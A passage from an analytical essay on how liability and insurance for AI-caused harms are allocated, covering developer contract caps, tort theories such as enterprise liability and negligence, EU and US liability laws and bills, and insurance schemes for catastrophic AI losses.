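Developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, warns of catastrophic losses beyond insurers' capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, the rising cost of insuring directors and officers, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable'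 Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company told investors it could face large and unpredictable claims over agents and was uncertain how far its contracts would protect it.

### Ability to pay, prevention or bargaining power

Developers might cap their liability because deployers can bear the losses more cheaply, because deployers can prevent them more cheaply, or because deployers have to accept the developers' terms.

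The first explanation has some merit, because a cap tied to fees protects a developer against correlated losses in a way that a fixed sum per customer might not. If one fault hit every customer at once, Anthropic would owe them at most a year's fees in total, leaving indemnities aside. It took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes gives $16.3 billion for the first half, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so it could pay such claims, although it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

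The leading developers leave copyright claims uncapped, which is a problem for this explanation. A developer worried mainly about its capacity to pay would cap those claims first, because a single ruling about training data could bring claims against every customer of a model. Anthropic has already had a copyright loss that its insurance did not fully cover.

The ability to prevent losses explains the copyright terms better. Only the developer chose the training data, and customers cannot inspect it. Anthropic also keeps control of the defence when it indemnifies a customer, which makes sense for a company that could face the same argument in many courts. OpenAI's rule about disabled filters fits this explanation too, since it leaves the loss with a customer who has switched off a precaution. Many smaller vendors presumably build on somebody else's model and so have less control over training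 data, which could be why so few of them offer the indemnity.

But the prevention explanation fails for faults that only the developer can fix. When an update makes a model worse, the deployer did not cause the fault and may be unable to detect it in time, yet the contract allocates the loss as it would for any other bad output. The explanation also does not easily explain why documentation warranties are scarce, since a vendor controls both its product and the documentation.

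The developer's stronger bargaining position only partly explains these terms. Suppose a higher cap is worth $5,000 a year to a deployer and would cost the developer $3,000 to provide. Even a developer with all the bargaining power would do better to offer the higher cap and charge up to $5,000 for it. Power by itself should therefore affect the price rather than the cap. It leads to inefficient caps when customers cannot judge what a cap is worth, which is a version of Bruce's point that the better-informed party will shift risk to the other. The developer may also refuse to sell higher caps because the customers with the riskiest uses would be the most eager to buy them.

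The largest developers give customers more protection on copyright than most AI vendors do, even though they have the most power to refuse it, which suggests that power alone does not decide the terms. Customers probably got this protection because they had read about the copyright lawsuits and knew to ask for it, whereas few could estimate the damage from a faulty update. Habit may explain the 12-month cap better than any of these explanations, since AI vendors cap their liability about as often as other software companies do, according to TermScout's figures.

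Researchers could distinguish between these explanations if they had negotiated contracts showing the price, the cap and the size of the customer. If customers with higher caps pay correspondingly more for otherwise similar service, the parties are probably trading risk according to its cost. If large customers get higher caps and lower prices for the same use, bargaining power is the more likely explanation, provided researchers can rule out that large customers are more careful.

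The new insurance exclusions allow another test of what determines contract terms. In the customs example, an exclusion made the developer the superior risk bearer in place of the deployer. If terms depend on the cost of bearing risk, deployers whose insurers added an exclusion in 2026 should obtain higher caps or wider indemnities at their next renewal than similar deployers whose insurers did not. If terms depend on who can prevent errors, the exclusion should make little difference, because it does not change what either party can do to avoid them. Researchers could start with publicly filed agreements like those in Bloomberg Law's search, but these would leave out most of the small deployers that accept a developer's standard terms online.

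## Liability rules for people outside the contract

Suppose a restaurant delivers meals with a robot that runs on a developer's AI model, and the robot knocks down a cyclist who has no contract with either company. Posner and Rosenfield could presume that contracting parties would agree to the cheapest allocation of a risk, because the contract price can compensate whoever takes it. That reasoning doesn't extend to the cyclist, because nobody offered her a price for taking the risk.

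This matters most when the victim can bear the loss more cheaply than the business. Suppose the risk costs the cyclist $10 a year through her own insurance and would cost the restaurant $12. A regular customer with the same costs could accept the risk in return for $11 off her meals, and each side would gain $1. If a court leaves the risk with the cyclist, the total cost is still $2 lower, but she is $10 worse off and the restaurant saves $12 without compensating her.

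Posner tried to extend the idea of consent to accidents in a 1980 article in the *Hofstra Law Review*. He argued that drivers would accept whichever liability rule minimized their combined cost of insurance and damages, since any of them might be the injurer or the victim. This is plausible for drivers, who impose similar risks on one another, but much less so for a cyclist who never orders from robots.

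### Spreading losses through prices

Tort law, which decides when someone must compensate a person he has injured, has its own reasons for making a business pay. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court upheld her award because the jury could infer negligence from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have held the bottler liable even without negligence. He wrote that responsibility should fall where it will most effectively reduce the danger from defective products. He added that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, and that this is needless because the manufacturer can insure the risk and have it "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". The court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, in an opinion by Traynor.

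Guido Calabresi turned this reasoning into a system in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He distinguished three categories: the cost of accidents and their prevention, the hardship that depends on who bears the loss, and the cost of running the legal system. Spreading a loss reduces the hardship, because taking $1 from each of 10,000 people hurts less than taking $10,000 from one. The superior risk bearer test covers prevention and something close to this hardship, but it leaves out most of the cost of moving money from one party to another. That omission is often harmless between contracting parties, who can adjust the price to reflect who bears the risk, but an outsider usually has to sue to recover a loss.

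Both of Traynor's reasons reappear in writing on AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) cites David Vladeck's 2014 argument that developers or manufacturers should pay because they can better absorb or spread the costs. He also cites economic studies which find that developers tend to be the cheapest cost avoiders, and that operators become less able to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous.

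### Enterprise liability and what it costs

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, comes close to the superior risk bearer test under another name. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault, because he thinks such injuries meet three conditions:

- The AI enterprise is "the cheapest deterrable cost avoider", meaning the cheapest cost avoider among those whose behaviour liability can change.
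- Consumers are "systematically undeterrable". They misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using dangerous AI products, so they have no financial reason to choose safer ones.
- The risk that remains is "idiosyncratic and insurable", which makes it reasonable for the enterprise to include cover in the price of the product.

Financial advice does not meet the insurability condition. When the market falls, an AI adviser's clients lose money at the same time, and more care by the adviser would not have prevented the losses. Enterprise liability would make the adviser guarantee results it cannot control. Logue would instead hold AI advisers to a heightened duty of care and duties of loyalty, with strict liability for failures of execution.

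His conditions are more convincing than the line he draws between physical and financial harm. If a faulty update made every robot of one type misjudge bicycles in the same week, the injuries would be physical but correlated. Wrong tariff codes cause financial losses, yet an insurer could cover them if the AI model made these mistakes at a steady rate and independently across customers. His conditions would therefore support enterprise liability for some financial errors and raise doubts about it for some injuries.

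Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, challenges the idea that a business can insure these injuries more cheaply than victims can. Many victims already have health insurance, so the business's liability insurance covers the same injury a second time. Businesses pass their liability costs on in prices, so the people the law protects pay for both. Even if strict liability makes AI safer, these people are worse off if the gain in safety is smaller than the extra cost of insurance.

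Health insurance and product liability lawsuits give a sense of how large that extra cost could be. The Affordable Care Act requires American health insurers in the large-employer market to spend at least 85% of premiums on care and on improving its quality. Overhead at the 15% limit adds about $18 to each $100 of medical bills. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell estimated that lawsuits add about $100 in legal and administrative expenses to each $100 that victims receive.

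The table applies these figures to $100 of insured medical bills. It assumes the health insurer recovers whatever the business pays, so nobody collects twice. The share of victims who win a negligence claim and the overhead of the no-fault scheme are invented.

| Rule | Medical bills | Health insurance overhead | Liability overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100 | $18 | $0 | $118 |
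| Negligence, if a quarter of the losses lead to payment | $100 | $18 | $25 | $143 |
| Strict liability through the courts | $100 | $18 | $100 | $218 |
| No-fault scheme with overhead of 25 cents per dollar paid | $100 | $18 | $25 | $143 |

On these numbers, strict liability through the courts would have to prevent about a third of the injuries that occur under negligence to cost less overall, and more once the cost of precautions is included. This supports Geistfeld, but the result depends heavily on the cost of lawsuits. Logue proposes a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, with scheduled benefits and an administrative body in place of the courts. If such a scheme kept its overhead to 25 cents per dollar, it would cost no more than negligence even if it prevented no additional injuries.

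Duplication is also a weaker objection for the cyclist than for the restaurant's customers, who pay for its liability insurance through the price of their meals. She gets the protection without paying for it, so strict liability can leave her better off even if it raises total costs. Health insurance also doesn't replace lost wages, so if she has no disability cover, compensation for lost earnings doesn't duplicate any insurance she has.

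### Negligence, or different rules for different uses

Geistfeld starts from a common view among tort scholars that victims will seldom be able to prove negligence or a defect because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think this difficulty is overstated, because a court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably, whether a design was defective or whether a statement was defamatory without reconstructing the system's reasoning. They would use negligence for some applications and harms, and products liability, strict liability or special legislation for others. The developer of a general-purpose model might then face several liability rules for that model, which would make its total exposure harder to price than that of a deployer working in a single trade.

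Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic about insurance. They point out that existing policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and they expect explicit AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. The AI exclusions that became available in 2026 threaten the coverage under existing policies, but they also give businesses a reason to buy explicit AI policies. Cyber insurance is an encouraging precedent because a single software flaw can also produce many claims at once, but it is a weaker guide to insuring catastrophic injury.

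In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products run. He argues partly that negligence accounts better than strict liability for benefits the developer does not capture. Suppose that releasing a model brings society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer earns $30 million, and causes $50 million of harm even when the developer takes every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it even though the benefits exceed the harm by $50 million. Under negligence, a developer that took those precautions would not be liable for the harm, so it would release the model.

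Negligence gives the developer the right incentive in this example, but it does so by leaving the $50 million loss with the victims, who may be poorly placed to absorb it. A public fund could compensate them without discouraging the release, though it would add administrative costs.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This resembles the inference that the *Escola* majority drew from the exploding bottle. It would also bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice, since a developer could seldom be sure of avoiding a trial. But he warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and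 concludes that governments also need to regulate in advance.

### Whom the laws and bills make liable

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects that cause death or personal injury, damage property, or destroy or corrupt data. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for work, or to any data used for work. A restaurant that merely uses a defective robot is not liable under the directive, although it may be under national negligence law.

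If the robot's AI model is a defective component, the cyclist can claim the full amount from either the robot's manufacturer or the model's developer. Whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. The directive lets a manufacturer give up that right by contract when its software supplier is a small company. No company can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

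These rules assign liability based on who made, imported or substantially modified the product, regardless of which company is better able to insure. The 1985 directive made some allowance for correlated losses by letting countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The new directive has no such cap, although one AI model can reach far more people than a batch of faulty bottles. It lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent.

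The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation to fill the gap.

Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It would create a federal claim against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. The liability is less strict than it sounds, because a victim who alleges a defective design must usually show that a reasonable alternative existed.

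A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then seek reimbursement. An insolvent developer could reimburse little, so the deployer would in effect guarantee its supplier's solvency. This is defensible under the superior risk bearer principle because a deployer, unlike the cyclist, can choose a well-insured supplier.

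The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability to a deployer for these harms. Courts would have to decide whether a cap of 12 months' fees is unreasonable. If courts struck down such caps, they would override the allocation of risk the parties had agreed to, which the contract version of the superior risk bearer rule never does.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft in December 2026. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On that description, the developer pays even if the deployer could have prevented or insured the loss more cheaply. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue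 developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply to operators as well as developers. It covers hacking by AI agents and includes criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

### Losses that no private party can insure

Any of these rules can fail if the liable company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award. A proposal in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, compares the possible scale of an AI catastrophe with the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large. The expected loss is $1.6 billion a year, but the developer can lose only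 $20 billion. Its own expected loss is therefore $2 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk.

Trout proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. For events that cause catastrophic losses, or easily could have, the AI developer alone would be liable to third parties, up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault. It would also have to carry insurance. The cap should be well above what the developer could pay by itself, so that compulsory insurance increases the amount available to victims. Trout gives $200 billion as an example. He doubts that a much higher cap would make developers more careful, and expects that it would mainly make them scale back their activity.

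Channelling all claims to the developer reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to one set of policies. It also removes the deployer's financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, which is acceptable only if deployers can do little about such events. Trout thinks the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. If so, compulsory insurance also helps by making them pay premiums now for a risk they might otherwise ignore.

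With a $200 billion cap and accurate premiums, the developer in the example would pay $20 million a year for the expected insured loss, ten times its previous stake. Victims would bear the remaining $1.58 billion of expected loss, which lies above the cap, unless the government compensates them. In the American nuclear system, insurance and contributions from all reactor owners supply roughly $16 billion for an accident. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has committed to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary.

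For risks that private insurers cannot cover, Trout envisages government reinsurance or indemnities. His companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government indemnify developers in return for compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk. Taxpayers would then bear the loss. They can spread it more widely than any insurer but cannot prevent it, so the fees have to give developers the incentive to reduce the risk. Because the fees are collected in advance, they would provide that incentive even for a disaster too large for anyone to pay compensation afterwards.

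The private part of the plan is also harder to carry out than the nuclear precedent implies. OpenAI's reported cover of at most $300 million is 0.15% of a $200 billion cap. Since Anthropic alone holds $131 billion by Mowshowitz's figure, that cap would no longer far exceed what the largest developers could pay.

Insurance can make a developer more or less careful. A developer that can afford to pay for routine injuries already has a reason to prevent them, and insurance weakens that reason unless the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium. The developer's own incentive to prevent catastrophes is already weak, so insurance reduces it less. Outsiders also cannot take their business elsewhere after an injury, as customers can. Compulsory insurance is therefore most useful for catastrophic harm to outsiders, and a mandate could exclude routine losses. It should also bar developers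 from satisfying it with a captive, an insurer they own themselves, because the risk would stay within the company.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer that the leading AI companies would own together. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, and so would have a reason to watch the other members. The members would know far more about the technology than an outside insurer would, but a pool of a few companies with similar models spreads risk poorly.

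The proposal in Lawfare would go further and make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what one of them could pay. It is modeled on the state associations that pay claims when an American insurer fails. Joint liability could make a careful company pay for a rival's recklessness, so it would be easier to defend if each company could inspect the others' precautions and refuse to share risk with any whose precautions were inadequate.
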